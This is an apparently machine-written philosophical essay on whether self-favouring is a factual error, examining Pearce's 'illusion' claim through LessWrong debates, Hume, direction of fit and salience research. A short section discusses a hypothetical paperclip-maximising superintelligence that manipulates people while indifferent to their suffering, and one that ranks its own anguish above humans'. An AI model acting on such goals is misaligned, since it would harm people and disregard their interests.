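# Is Self-Favouring a Factual Mistake? The Claim That Egocentric Concern Is an Illusion

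## The claim that self-favouring is an illusion, and the objection to it

Egocentric concern is the habit of giving one's own experiences or interests more weight in choice than the equal experiences or interests of others. Almost everyone has it to some degree, and moral philosophers have long argued over how much of it is morally acceptable. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to end suffering throughout the living world, makes the separate claim that it is a factual mistake. He thinks that someone who favours herself is wrong about the world, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would notice the error and stop. His critics reply that an egoist, an agent whose final aim is its own good, can have all the facts right and still care mostly about itself.

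Pearce's position, called the illusion claim here, is that egocentric concern rests on a false or distorted representation of the world. For the claim to be true, the false representation must sustain the self-favouring, not merely accompany it. A man may wrongly think he is the cleverest person in his town and also keep the largest slice of cake for himself, without the belief having anything to do with the cake. The correction test checks for this connection by giving the agent every relevant truth and seeing whether its self-favouring choices change. A thirsty traveller walking towards a mirage changes course when she learns there is no water there. If Pearce is right, an egoist who learned everything relevant would change their choices too.

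### Pearce's argument

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, a chapter on the future of intelligence, Pearce (2012) describes an "egocentric delusion", the impression that the world centres on one's own existence. He regards our inability to fully understand another being's point of view as an intellectual failure as well as a moral one, because that point of view is an objective feature of nature. He thinks ordinary people share this deficit with sociopaths and that technology could eventually cure it.

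He gave a fuller version a year later, more or less by accident. *Decision Theory FAQ* is a primer on rational choice that two users of the discussion forum LessWrong, Luke and crazy88, published there in 2013. One of its examples concerns a diner called Jane, who is choosing between hamburger and monkfish at a restaurant she does not know. The monkfish will be wonderful if the chef is world-class and terrible if not, while any chef can produce an edible hamburger. A cautious rule called maximin, which tells an agent to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, recommends the hamburger. Pearce, a vegan, objected that Jane had discounted the much stronger preference of a cow not to be harmed, and was therefore irrational. He had not intended to start a rival theory of decision, he explained afterwards, but a long argument followed, and he kept his side of it in HedWeb's *Less wrong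 or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a page on his own website. Taken together with the chapter, his comments amount to something like this:

1. Each mind runs a model of its surroundings with its own body at the centre, and has direct access to no experience except its own, here and now.
2. Natural selection built minds this way because the arrangement helped their genes to spread.
3. The model brings with it a sense, usually implicit, that one is special and that beings elsewhere are somehow less real.
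4. The scientific picture of the world contains no privileged viewpoint, so all first-person facts are on a par.
5. The sense of being special is therefore false.
6. Rational action requires an accurate picture of the world.
7. An ideally rational agent would therefore correct for the bias, and would weigh every preference that its action affects by the strength of that preference, whoever has it.

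Pearce uses the phrase "view from nowhere", made famous by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, for the standpoint that scientists aspire to and an ideal agent would adopt. He says that building a bias towards human beings into the theory of rational choice makes no more sense than building an Earth-centred bias into physics. He sees the same distortion in how people treat their kin and their own future. Posting on LessWrong as davidpearce, he remarked that a parent might sacrifice a small and distant country rather than lose a child, because the child seems inherently more important than a place the parent knows little about.

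Jane's counterpart in Pearce's comments is Jill, who carefully weighs the preferences of other subjects of experience before she acts. She won't discount a stronger preference because it belongs to someone else, or to a cow. Pearce thinks a hamburger gives only slightly more pleasure than a veggieburger, while having one's throat slit is dreadful, so Jill leaves the cow alone. He still says that a human being, a pig or a cow takes priority over a mosquito when their interests conflict, because he regards the mosquito as less sentient.

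Let *s* be the strength of Jane's preference for the burger, *c* the strength of the cow's preference to stay alive, and *w* the weight Jane gives to the cow's preferences relative to her own. She orders the burger when *s* is greater than *w* × *c*. Suppose *s* is 1 and *c* is 100. Jill, whose *w* is 1, orders something else, while Jane orders the burger if her *w* is below 0.01. Jane would also order it if she weighed the cow's preferences equally but wrongly believed that the cow hardly minded being killed. Correcting that belief might change her order. But if she orders the burger because her *w* is low, she may already know exactly how much the cow minds, so Pearce has to show that a low *w* is itself an error about something.

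Pearce also needs *s* and *c* to lie on one scale, which the ordinary theory of rational choice does not provide. In the *Decision Theory FAQ*, utility is a set of numbers that represents one agent's own preferences, and Luke and crazy88 warn against confusing it with happiness or with the total utility that utilitarian philosophers discuss. Jane's numbers and a cow's numbers therefore have no common unit. Pearce looks for one in experience. He believes that the axis from pain to pleasure reveals "the world's inbuilt metric" of value and disvalue, though he admits he may be mistaking a quirk of his own mind for a feature of all minds. An inbuilt metric is a large assumption, and the observation that everyone sees the world from somewhere does not support it.

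Pearce's most persuasive comparison is with imprudence. Jane knows that tomorrow she will strongly wish not to have a hangover, but she keeps drinking with friends because tonight that desire is more vivid. Most people would call this irrational. Pearce thinks that eating the burger is the same sort of failure, because it also satisfies a weaker preference that happens to be more immediate. The comparison works well against anyone who thinks that vividness is a good reason in itself. It works less well against an egoist, who already cares about how she will feel tomorrow and can admit that she neglected her own aim by drinking, but who has no such aim concerning the cow. Pearce expects a tougher critic to object that only the agent's preferences at this moment matter to rational choice, and he answers that a single moment would be an extraordinarily poor basis for a theory of rational agency.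 He may be right, but an egoist can agree with him and take her whole life into account without giving any weight to the cow's preferences.

Some readers objected first to the vocabulary. One commenter replied to Pearce's opening remark that people on the forum use "rationality" to mean either getting what you want or believing what is true, and that neither tells you what to want. Pearce answered that anyone can stipulate a definition on which Jane counts as rational, and asked why her usage should be preferred. The two sides could settle that disagreement by using different words. But Pearce also says that Jane's sense of being privileged is false, and whether it is false doesn't depend on how "rational" is defined.

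### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Pearce called the egocentric picture of rational choice solipsistic. Solipsism is the doctrine that only one's own mind exists, so an egoist who accepted it would be making a factual error. A commenter whom Pearce addresses as Tim objected that this was a gross misdescription, because egoists know that other people have minds and simply care more about themselves. Tim also thought "illusion" was unfair, because an illusion distorts what the senses convey and egoism does not.

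Pearce replied that some illusions, such as mirages, are particular, but that natural selection has built a general one into everybody, the illusion of being at the centre of the universe. He wrote that he and Tim each live in a separate virtual world centred on their own body-image.

Tim had several good answers to this. Each of us really is at the centre of our own perspective, so a model that places us there is accurate in that respect. Educated people do not conclude from seeing the world through their own eyes that they are at the centre of the universe. A camera also records the world from one spot, and Tim preferred to call its picture limited or incomplete. If every picture taken from somewhere counts as an illusion, we can no longer use the word to distinguish accurate perceptions from misleading ones. He also pointed out that evolution is irrelevant, since a robot would also be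 at the centre of its own world, because that is where its sensors and motors are.

Tim's robot example can be extended. An engineer could give such a robot a map with itself at the origin, then program it to carry other people's shopping until its battery failed. The robot's map would be as centred on itself as any animal's, but it would do nothing for its own sake. Another contributor to the thread made a similar point about people, that even the most altruistic person alive sees everything from where she stands. Perceiving the world from one's own position is therefore different from putting oneself at the centre of one's concern, and Pearce cannot get from the first to the second by describing how perception works.

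In his better reply to Tim, he concedes most of this. He admits that few people have outright delusions of being the Messiah, and that nobody who spelled out the egocentric bias would defend it. But he thinks the bias operates below the level of stated belief, as a feeling that this here-and-now is privileged and that sentient beings in other times and places have a second-rate kind of existence. His evidence is how people treat other sentient beings.

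This is a hypothesis about human psychology, and it could be true of many people, but his evidence for it is weak. The hidden belief is supposed to explain callous behaviour, but an agent with a low *w* and no hidden belief would behave the same way. Telling the two apart would require signs of the belief other than self-favouring choices, such as mistakes about others that people have nothing to gain by making.

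When Tim complained that Pearce was treating all perception as illusion, Pearce offered a comparison with dreaming. A dreamer is wrong about the particular events of the dream, and also wrong in assuming that she is awake. Pearce wanted to show that one can identify a pervasive error without doubting the senses altogether, and the comparison does show this. But "I am awake" is a definite statement, false while the dream lasts, and the dreamer discovers this when she wakes up. It is hard to find a similar false statement that an egoist must believe. Few egoists believe the false statement "I am at the centre of the universe", while "I am at the centre of my own view" and, for an egoist, "My pain matters more to me than yours does" are both true. Pearce needs the egoist to believe something stronger, that her pain has a special standing in the order of things, but she can favour herself without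 having any opinion about that.

One of Pearce's own examples illustrates the problem. He imagines Jane and Jill as slave-owners who want a comfortable life and don't believe in objective moral facts. Both know that their slaves want freedom more strongly than they want comfort. Jill frees her slaves. Jane acknowledges that her slaves' preference is stronger but keeps them anyway, reasoning that the slaves have no means of getting what they want. By Pearce's own description, Jane has the value of *c* right, so she already knows the relevant truth and it has not changed her mind.

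Pearce could say that Jane must be mistaking a limit on what she can feel for a fact about what is real, the error he says Jill avoids, but nothing in the story requires this. Jane's stated reasoning is about power, and Pearce himself wonders whether he is describing rationality or realpolitik. His other reply is that Jane's knowledge is too thin. She knows that the slaves' preference is stronger, but she cannot represent it as though it were her own, and if she could do so perfectly, she could not disregard it. He says much the same of the psychopath, who he agrees can know that his victims suffer. Whether full knowledge of this kind would bring concern is a question about experience and motivation, not about whether anyone feels special. A woman with no illusions about her place in the universe might still lack it. Pearce therefore has two arguments, one about viewpoints and one about how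 fully we can know another mind, and he tends to fall back on the second when Tim challenges the first.

Pearce also has to explain how an agent with a body can be impartial. Tim objected that embodied agents need privileged frames of reference because they are always somewhat out of touch with distant events, and larger agents are more so. Pearce accepted the practical point and said that an ideal agent need not take account of suffering in regions of the universe she cannot affect. This is sensible and leaves his principle intact, since the limit comes from what she can affect, and she can affect the cow.

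### Superintelligence and the limits Pearce sets

If self-favouring is a cognitive failing, one would expect a superintelligence, an agent that greatly exceeds human beings in nearly all cognitive work, to be free of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis counts against this expectation. It holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It would turn people into paperclips if that raised the total, but it is not an egoist, because it would do the same to itself. The example is relevant here because it raises more starkly the question of whether a mind could know everything about other people's suffering and not care.

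Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on artificial intelligence who founded LessWrong, argued in the comments under the *Decision Theory FAQ* that a paperclip maximiser could predict and manipulate people perfectly well, understand why they find happiness compelling, and stay unmoved because happiness is not a paperclip. A comment in the same thread supposes that an intelligence can predict how many paperclips each action would produce, search for plans that would produce unusually many, and work out how to design other minds that are good at both tasks. These are all questions of fact, and a system that acted on the answers would be a paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks such a system is impossible would have to say that a superintelligence cannot know the answers.

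Pearce makes a big concession to the orthogonality thesis, which he leaves more or less intact for machines without feeling. In a comment preserved on HedWeb, he wrote that one can imagine "narrow" superintelligences that convert cows and humans alike into paperclips with no insight into what this means for the victims. He had already said in the 2012 chapter that someone might program an unfeeling robot to fill the world with bliss or with misery, and that the robot could neither know nor care which. He thinks present-day digital computers feel nothing, and he predicts, from a theory of consciousness that he admits is not mainstream, that classical computers will never be conscious in any significant way.

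Pearce's prediction is about what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, which he tentatively expects to come from our biological descendants, once they have rewritten their own genes. His chapter gives six provisional criteria for it. Such a mind binds its perceptions into a single model of the world and has a self, or something that functions as one. It is very good at taking other perspectives, and it can reason in many states of consciousness, including some that no human has yet experienced. It has the abilities that IQ tests measure. It can also distinguish the important from the trivial, which Pearce includes because he thinks intelligence involves understanding what matters.

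That last criterion is suspect. If a mind must be right about what matters to count as full-spectrum, and other people's suffering matters, then an indifferent superintelligence fails to qualify by definition, and its failure is no evidence about whether knowledge leads to concern. Pearce concedes that what matters is "hugely contentious". He would presumably rely more on perspective-taking, since he says that a full-spectrum mind cares because it can represent others so completely. But then his case depends on the argument about knowing other minds, and the observation that science has no privileged viewpoint adds little to it.

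Pearce is less sure of the outcome than his talk of delusion suggests. In reply to Yudkowsky's paperclip example, he proposes a closer parallel to Jane, a superintelligence that fully understands both her preference and the cow's. He thinks that whether such a mind could discount the stronger preference is a question of cognitive competence and not just of altruism, but he then says he doesn't know the answer for any posthuman mind. He also accepts that if a shortage of paperclips caused a superintelligence far more anguish than any human can feel, it would be entitled to put its own anguish ahead of ours, a consequence few altruists would welcome.

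## Conceptual analysis: how salience differs from error

Part of the trouble between Pearce and Tim is that the word "illusion" can refer to several different conditions. Suppose that Ruth and a stranger have each fallen on a mountain and are waiting for rescue in a hut with a single dose of painkiller. On some common scale, Ruth's pain is 3 and the stranger's is 9. The dose will end the pain of whoever takes it, and there isn't enough to share. Ruth takes it herself. Any of the following could explain why:

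- She has a false belief. She thinks the stranger has bruised his ribs, when in fact he has broken several.
- She is facing a misleading appearance. The stranger is stoical and looks comfortable, and he goes on looking comfortable after he has told her about his ribs and she has believed him.
- She lacks information. She hasn't asked what happened to him and has no opinion about it.
- Her attention is uneven. She knows about the ribs, but her ankle throbs and her thoughts keep returning to it.
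- She gives the two pains unequal weight. She knows how bad his is, has thought about it for some time, and counts it for less than her own.

The false belief and the misleading appearance are errors in the ordinary sense, since each represents the stranger as in less pain than he is. Missing information becomes an error only if Ruth fills the gap with a bad guess. Unequal weight does not seem to represent the stranger at all. Some philosophers think a weight can still be incorrect, because there are facts about how much other people's suffering matters, but Ruth could be wrong about those facts while being right about everything in the hut. Uneven attention is the hardest of the five to classify.

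The conditions also need different remedies. Evidence should correct the false belief, asking a question would fill the gap in Ruth's knowledge, and a groan from the other bunk might redirect her attention. What would change the weight she gives the other person's suffering is less obvious. In practice the conditions cause one another, since people who care little about strangers ask them few questions and so underestimate what they are going through.

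### Weights and estimates

Ruth's choice can be written as a sum. For each option *a*, she takes every individual *i* who comes to mind, estimates the harm *e* that the option would leave that individual with, multiplies it by the weight *w* that she gives to that individual, and adds up the results:

*H*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ(*a*)

She then picks the option with the lowest total. People don't actually do this arithmetic in a mountain hut, but it distinguishes a mistake about someone's suffering, which appears in *e*, from self-favouring, which appears in *w*, as it did for Jane and the cow.

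Suppose Ruth gives her own pain a weight of 1. If she hands over the dose, her pain of 3 remains. If she keeps it, the stranger's pain of 9 remains, though she estimates it at 4. Her choice then depends on the weight she gives his pain.

| Weight on the stranger | Weighted harm to him at her estimate of 4 | Her choice | Weighted harm at the true figure of 9 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | gives him the dose | 7.2 | gives him the dose |
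| 0.5 | 2 | keeps it | 4.5 | gives him the dose |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | keeps it | 1.8 | keeps it |

When the weight is 0.5, Ruth's mistake explains her choice, and correcting it reverses the choice. She makes the same mistake when the weight is 0.2, but correcting it does not change what she does. She gives the dose away at an estimate of 4 if her weight is above three-quarters, and at an estimate of 9 if it is above one-third, so correcting her estimate changes her choice only if her weight is between one-third and three-quarters.

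A change of choice is also weaker evidence for Pearce than it looks. The Ruth whose weight is 0.5 does the generous thing once she knows the facts, but she still favours herself. If the stranger's pain had been 5, she would have counted it as 2.5 and kept the dose. With accurate estimates, she is indifferent when his pain equals 3 divided by *w*, which is 6 for a weight of 0.5 and 15 for a weight of 0.2. It is 3 only if she weighs the two of them equally, as Pearce's ideal agent would. So anyone running the correction test would have to give Ruth the facts, then vary the stranger's pain to find the point at which she switches.

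An onlooker who sees Ruth keep the dose cannot tell from that alone whether she is mistaken about his pain. A weight of 0.5 and an estimate of 4 produce the same total, 2, as a weight of two-ninths and an accurate estimate of 9. Asking her how much pain she thinks he is in would help, particularly if she stood to gain something by answering correctly.

The formula has no symbol for salience. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *Virtue and Salience*, define a salient feature as one that exerts an involuntary pull on an agent's attention. Their example is a black-and-white picture of a fruit bowl with one bright yellow banana. Most people's eyes go to the banana, but someone who found circles striking and processed colour differently might notice the oranges instead. Salience is therefore relative to the agent. The salience of Ruth's ankle is a fact about Ruth, and the stranger could easily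 understand it, since his own ribs presumably stand out to him.

Salience can affect the estimate. The economists Kwon and Shleifer and their colleagues (2025) found that people's answers to standard statistical problems shift with irrelevant changes in how the problem is described. They propose that people represent each hypothesis by its most salient features and neglect others that may be more relevant. Ruth would be doing something similar if she judged the stranger's pain from his calm face and ignored his shallow breathing. Her estimate would be wrong because of salience, and a doctor could correct it.

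Salience can also affect how much weight an agent's concern carries at a given moment. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell distinguish the desires we always have from those we are currently feeling, and note that nobody could feel the force of everything she cares about at once. They cite the obedience experiments of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who asked people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a victim. In one version participants could hear the victim but not see him, and in another they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. Obedience fell significantly as the victim came closer. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell think closeness brought out a concern participants already had, which amounts to a temporary rise in *w*. This is plausible, although physical contact with the victim may also teach participants something about how much he minds, which would raise *e* as well.

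Finally, salience can determine whose pain Ruth considers at all. If the stranger is lying silently in the next room and Ruth has forgotten about him, his pain adds nothing to her total, whatever weight she would have given it. She could be as impartial as Jill, the considerate diner in Pearce's example, and still take the dose. Sophie Archer describes a comparable lapse in *Salience and what matters*, in which a listener at a political rally agrees so strongly with the speaker that she misses an obvious fallacy. Noticing the fallacy and dismissing it would be a different failing. Similarly, an egoist notices the other person and decides against him, whereas a forgetful Ruth needs only a reminder. Philosophers at the University of Oslo, in *Two Research Strands and Five Sub-projects*, propose to treat attention as an independent factor in models of decision, and cases like this are a good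 reason to do so.

### Appearances that survive correction

The correction test is about choices, not about whether things stop looking the way they did. The Müller-Lyer figure has two lines of equal length, one with ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other with the arrowheads reversed so that they splay outwards. The line with the splayed ends looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both.

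Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, the write-up of a podcast interview with a philosopher of perception, includes a similar case. Two identical parallelograms, drawn as tabletops, appear to have different proportions, and knowing about the trick hardly helps. The usual explanation is that the visual system must use built-in or learned assumptions to infer a three-dimensional scene from inadequate evidence. Munton doubts that a person's stated beliefs can alter this process.

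This gives Pearce a fair reply to some of what Tim said. If the sense of being special is as implicit as Pearce thinks, an egoist can sincerely deny that she is the centre of the universe and still have the illusion, just as someone can sincerely say "the lines are equal" and still see them as unequal.

But someone who knows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal doesn't act on the appearance. If asked to cut a rod to the length of each line, she will cut two equal rods. If egocentric concern were an illusion of this kind, we would expect informed people to go on feeling that their own pain was the important one, but to divide a painkiller as if it were not. Some people do behave like this, but many others know that a stranger is worse off and still keep the dose. When informed people still have the feeling and still act on it, the comparison with the lines gives Pearce's view much less support.

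It doesn't refute him either, because people sometimes act on appearances that they know to be false. A tourist who accepts that a glass floor will hold her may still be unable to walk across it. Her fear would pass the revised test, since it still controls what she does after she has learned the truth. But she differs from a contented egoist in her attitude to her own behaviour. She wishes she could cross, so she would gladly take a harmless pill that removed her fear. If Ruth is an egoist, she will turn down a pill that would make her weigh everyone's pain equally, because an impartial Ruth would give away the painkiller. Pearce might say that the illusion also controls her decision about the pill, but then it is hard to think of any choice she could make that would count against him.

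The test can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose Ruth hears that the stranger's pain is 9 and keeps the dose, but gives it to him when he screams. Perhaps the scream taught her something about what a pain of 9 is like. Or perhaps she already knew, and the scream only drew her attention to his pain. To tell which, a tester would have to give her the facts without making his pain more salient, or vary the two separately. If a change in salience alone changes her choice, she was inattentive, not misinformed.

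### Whether salience can be wrong

Pearce could accept all this and still insist that inattention is a kind of mistake. His best support probably comes from several philosophers who have recently argued that what stands out to a person can be open to criticism even when all her beliefs are true.

Jessie Munton, in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience* (2021), argues that some forms of prejudice consist entirely in how a person's information is organised. The information may be accurate and well supported, and the prejudice need not show in behaviour. The Hear This Idea interview describes a woman, Mary, for whom the word "Muslim" brings to mind the terrorist attacks she has seen on the news. Her many other beliefs about Muslims are just as accurate and less negative, but they come to mind more slowly. In a later book, *Priority and Prejudice* (2025), Munton argues against the view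 that prejudice requires a false or irrational belief that a group is inferior. Similarly, the thesis *Salience Perspectives* points out that two newspaper articles with the same information but different headlines can leave readers with quite different things uppermost in their minds.

Ruth could be like Mary. She might have only true beliefs about herself and the stranger, organised so that everything about her ankle comes to mind at once and everything about his ribs comes slowly, if at all. But unevenness alone cannot make this a fault. In another of Munton's examples, the parents of Esther, an unexceptional child, know her good and bad points and think of the good ones first, which most people would call love. Munton therefore needs a standard for when information is *unduly* organised around something, and she wants that standard to be epistemic, concerned with knowledge and reasoning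 and not only with kindness. One standard she discusses in the interview is cognitive flexibility, the ability to reach true beliefs reliably across many different subjects.

By that standard some egoists do badly. A man who can think only about himself will misread his colleagues and fail to notice that his marriage is in trouble. But a good confidence trickster does well. He notices his victim's loneliness before her friends do, keeps it in mind, and estimates accurately how much she will suffer when the money has gone. Her suffering is highly salient to him but has no weight in his decisions. A nurse with a migraine may be in the opposite position, barely able to think about anything except her pain but still seeing to her patients first. Salience and weight often go together, but either can be high while the other is low, so a flaw in how an agent's attention is organised cannot be what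 makes her an egoist.

Watzl, in *The Ethics of Attention*, sets out a more general framework, in which a mind is always ranking its own current states, so that hearing the drums may take priority over hearing the guitar, and attention is the activity of managing that ranking. Norms of attention, if there are any, are norms for managing it well. Some concern what a person attends to and others how she attends to it. Some depend on the results of attention, while others would apply whatever the results were. Norms may also be based on the person's own good, on moral demands or on the value of knowing things.

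Watzl replies to the objection that nobody can be at fault for what catches her eye. He argues that we judge whether an emotion fits its object without first asking if the person could control it, and that we could judge salience the same way. This seems right, since resentment of a friend who has done nothing wrong is misplaced even if one cannot help feeling it.

Pearce wanted to show that Ruth had made an intellectual error, so he needs a norm concerned with knowledge. A norm based on Ruth's own good might tell her to attend to her ankle. A moral norm might tell her to attend to the stranger, but breaking it would make her callous or thoughtless. Watzl's examples suggest some candidates for the norm Pearce needs. In one, a doctor correctly believes that her patient is free of cancer, but she has only glanced at the X-ray and missed a dark spot that would have given her pause. Some philosophers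 would say that she does not know the patient is well, because she failed to attend to what she should have. In another, an employer dwells on the strengths in some applicants' CVs and the weaknesses in others', depending on which group they belong to. She will probably hire the wrong person, and her pattern of attention may itself be irrational if it rests on an irrational view of the group. Both women are conducting an inquiry badly, but an egoist who has carefully examined the stranger's injuries before turning back to her ankle is not neglecting an unfinished inquiry.

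A case that Watzl takes from the philosopher Lawrence Blum comes closer to what Pearce wants. John and Joan are on the subway, and both can see a woman struggling with heavy shopping. Her discomfort strikes Joan but barely registers with John. Blum says that if John is generally like this, he "misses something of the moral reality confronting him". This resembles a failure of perception, although John may know that the woman is uncomfortable. He misses that her discomfort calls for something from him, and whether this is a fact that a person can miss is a question for moral philosophy, not for the study of attention. Watzl himself describes the content of salience as more like a command to put something first than a statement, and a command can be bad but not false.

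Chappell and Yetter-Chappell also think that our character depends partly on what we find salient, and they distinguish this from error. The philosopher Julia Driver had argued that modest people underestimate themselves, which would make modesty a virtue that requires a false belief. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell reply with a case in which a demon will destroy the world unless Claire, who is modest, assesses her own abilities accurately. She goes through the evidence, gives the right answer, and then lets her mind drift back to things that interest her more. She was modest throughout and believed nothing false. Likewise, if the fate of the world depended on it, Ruth could say correctly that the stranger's pain was three times hers, and then go back to worrying about her ankle.

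In a footnote, Chappell and Yetter-Chappell consider someone rather like Ruth. He admits that he is no more important than anyone else from a God's-eye view, but says that he isn't taking that view and is busy attending to how awesome he is. They say that he hasn't truly internalised the egalitarian outlook, because he keeps his moral belief too separate from his everyday point of view. Pearce would agree, and the diagnosis fits many people who profess equality and live otherwise. But by Chappell and Yetter-Chappell's account the man's belief is true, and his fault is that it has so little effect on him. An egoist who never accepted that everyone matters equally has no such belief to internalise. According to another footnote, Helen Yetter-Chappell is herself unpersuaded that each of us is one person among moral equals.

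Their account of blame suggests a second test to use alongside the correction test. They think that letting a child drown in front of you reveals a worse character than failing to give to famine relief, even if both omissions are equally wrong, because the drowning child's need is so much harder to ignore that someone who can ignore it must care very little. To find out how much weight Ruth gives the stranger's pain, one could give her the facts, make the pain as salient as possible, and see what she does. If she still keeps the dose, ignorance and inattention are unlikely explanations.

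It is also unclear whether an ideal agent would find everyone's needs equally salient. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell doubt this for near and distant needs, because we are usually better placed to meet the near ones. The same reasoning applies to one's own body. Ruth is best able to keep weight off her ankle, so it is useful for her to keep noticing the pain. An agent who found every pain in the world equally salient would do little to relieve any of them.

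### Vividness and distance

Even if salience is not itself an error, egocentric concern might depend on it in a way that undermines the concern. In *The Retreat of Reason*, Ingmar Persson (2005) argues that a rational life would require us to give up our bias towards ourselves and our biases about time. In the chapter *Self-concern and Self-approval*, he takes it as established that the bias towards oneself has no rational justification, and looks for its causes.

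One obvious possible explanation of Ruth's self-favouring is that she feels her own pain but has to imagine the stranger's, so her idea of his pain is bound to be less vivid. Nobody thinks that imagining a pain less vividly is a reason to discount it. People who underrate tomorrow's hangover for this reason will admit that they were mistaken. If Ruth's self-favouring came entirely from this difference in vividness, it would rest on something she herself would not defend.

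We can use the model to show how much depends on that "if". Suppose the weight Ruth applies is her settled concern for the stranger multiplied by the vividness with which she pictures his pain, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An applied weight of 0.2 could come from a concern of 1 and a vividness of 0.2, and then a perfectly vivid idea of his pain would make her impartial. It could also come from a concern of 0.4 and a vividness of 0.5. Perfect vividness would then raise the weight to 0.4 and his weighted pain to 3.6, so she would give him the dose but still favour herself. Or it could come from a concern of 0.2 and a vividness of 1, in which case her idea of his pain could not become more vivid and nothing would change. Which of these describes people is a question for psychology, and the answer may vary from person to person. Listing vividness among the causes of self-favouring therefore does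 not show that it is the only cause.

Persson also thinks that giving up our biases is overwhelmingly hard, and that the effort makes our lives less fulfilling and even hinders us from doing good efficiently. If he is right, people convinced that self-favouring is irrational would often still favour themselves, like the tourist at the edge of the glass floor.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume compared the effect of distance on sympathy with its effect on sight. He observed that we sympathise more with people near us than with people far away, yet approve of the same moral qualities in China as in England. Objects look smaller as they recede, but we don't conclude that they have shrunk, because experience has taught us to correct for distance. We make a similar correction when we judge character, by setting aside our own position and taking a general point of view that others can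 share. A man may feel more warmly towards his own faithful servant than towards Marcus Brutus without thinking that the servant has the finer character.

The comparison with sight fits estimates very well. A distant famine makes a faint impression, and someone who inferred that it was a small famine would be like a child who took a distant ship for a toy. The comparison fits weights less well. We can sail up to the ship and measure it, whereas Hume's general point of view is a standard that people adopt so that they can talk about character without constantly contradicting each other. Hume also admits that our feelings often fail to follow the correction, which may change only what we say. The man still feels more for his servant than for Brutus, and Hume does not call this a mistake.

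Some people do act on the correction. In *Overriding virtue*, Chappell (2019) calls their disposition "abstract benevolence", a readiness to let considerations of the greater good override the pull of smaller but more emotionally salient needs. Many people find this callous, but Chappell thinks it an important virtue for imperfect people today. It would help the stranger, since Ruth could hand over the dose while still unable to think about anything but her ankle. But she would already have to care about the greater good. A carpenter who distrusts her eye uses a ruler because she wants the planks to fit, and an egoist has no corresponding wish for the two pains to count alike.

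## Logical arguments: whether a preference can be true or false

Hume would not have called the lack of such a wish a mistake, because he thought no wish could be true or false. In the second book of the *Treatise*, he argues that a belief is a kind of copy, and that it is false when it disagrees with the thing it copies. Ruth's belief that the stranger has only bruised his ribs is false because his ribs are broken. A passion, Hume's word for both desires and emotions, has no "representative quality". He says his anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall. A passion therefore has nothing to disagree with and cannot be false.

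Hume accepts that he would not be offending against reason if he preferred "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger. He says the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, so he is not recommending selfishness. The same goes for preferring what one admits is one's own lesser good to one's greater. This undercuts Pearce's comparison with the hangover, because Hume wouldn't have called Jane irrational for continuing to drink, provided she knew what she was choosing.

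Hume allows us to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone fears a burglar but the noise downstairs is the cat. Or the person may be wrong about causes and effects, and choose means that won't achieve her end. Even then, Hume says, the false judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. In his example, he longs for a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and the longing stops once someone convinces him that it doesn't. This is an early version of the correction test, but Hume is too confident about the result. He says that passions yield to reason without opposition as soon as we see the mistake, yet people on a glass floor can stay afraid even when they know it is safe.

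Egoists can make both kinds of mistake. A man might hoard medicine for a disease he doesn't have, or cheat his friends for money and end up poorer than if he had kept their friendship. Learning the truth would change his behaviour, but he would still be an egoist. For Pearce to be right, self-concern itself must rest on a false supposition, perhaps one about what a self is. Hume's argument doesn't rule that out.

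Hume also explains why people think that reason corrects their selfishness. Calm passions, such as benevolence, kindness to children and a general appetite for good, move us without much agitation. Reasoning doesn't feel like much either, so we confuse the two. Jill may feel that she has corrected an error when she leaves the cow alone, but Hume would say that a calm desire has outweighed a more violent one. He also counts the love of life as a calm passion, however, so a cool, calculating egoist could just as easily mistake her self-concern for reason.

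The weak point in the argument is the claim that passions do not refer to anything. Hume himself says, one section earlier, that the object of anger is always a creature with thought and consciousness. Ruth's desire is also about something, the end of her pain. If desires are about things, they represent in some sense, and a Humean has to find another way to say what they lack.

### Direction of fit

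In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. Both lists say butter, but they differ in what has to change when the words and the shopping don't match. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

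Thirty years later, Michael Smith turned the metaphor into an account of what beliefs and desires do. Roughly, when someone perceives that something isn't so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire for it tends to last and disposes her to bring it about. If Ruth believes that her ankle has stopped hurting, a stab of pain will end that belief, but she will want it to stop hurting as much as ever and will go to the medicine box.

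On this account, a desire that the world doesn't match is unsatisfied, not false. Some desires depend on beliefs, as Ruth's desire for the tablet depends on her belief that it's a painkiller. Basic preferences, such as her preference for not being in pain, don't depend on a belief in this way. The Humean view is that they are not truth-apt, which means they can't be true or false, and that beliefs alone don't determine them. The statement "I would rather my pain stopped than his" can still be false, because it reports a preference and Ruth could be wrong about what she prefers. But if she does have the preference, it isn't a further opinion about the two pains. In the sum that describes her choice, she can get *e* wrong, but *w* is not an estimate of anything.

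Direction of fit doesn't fully establish the Humean's conclusion. It shows that wanting the pain to stop is different from believing that it has stopped, which nobody had denied, but not that it is different from believing that it would be *good* if the pain stopped. Even a shopping list can be mistaken. Someone who lists butter when there is plenty in the fridge has misjudged what the household needs, and a desire might be wrong in the same way if it contains a judgement about what is worth having. Nor can the Humean safely cite Anscombe in support, since Milona and Schroeder, in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, count her among the defenders of the guise of the good, the thesis that when we desire something it seems good to us.

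### What a superintelligence could know and ignore

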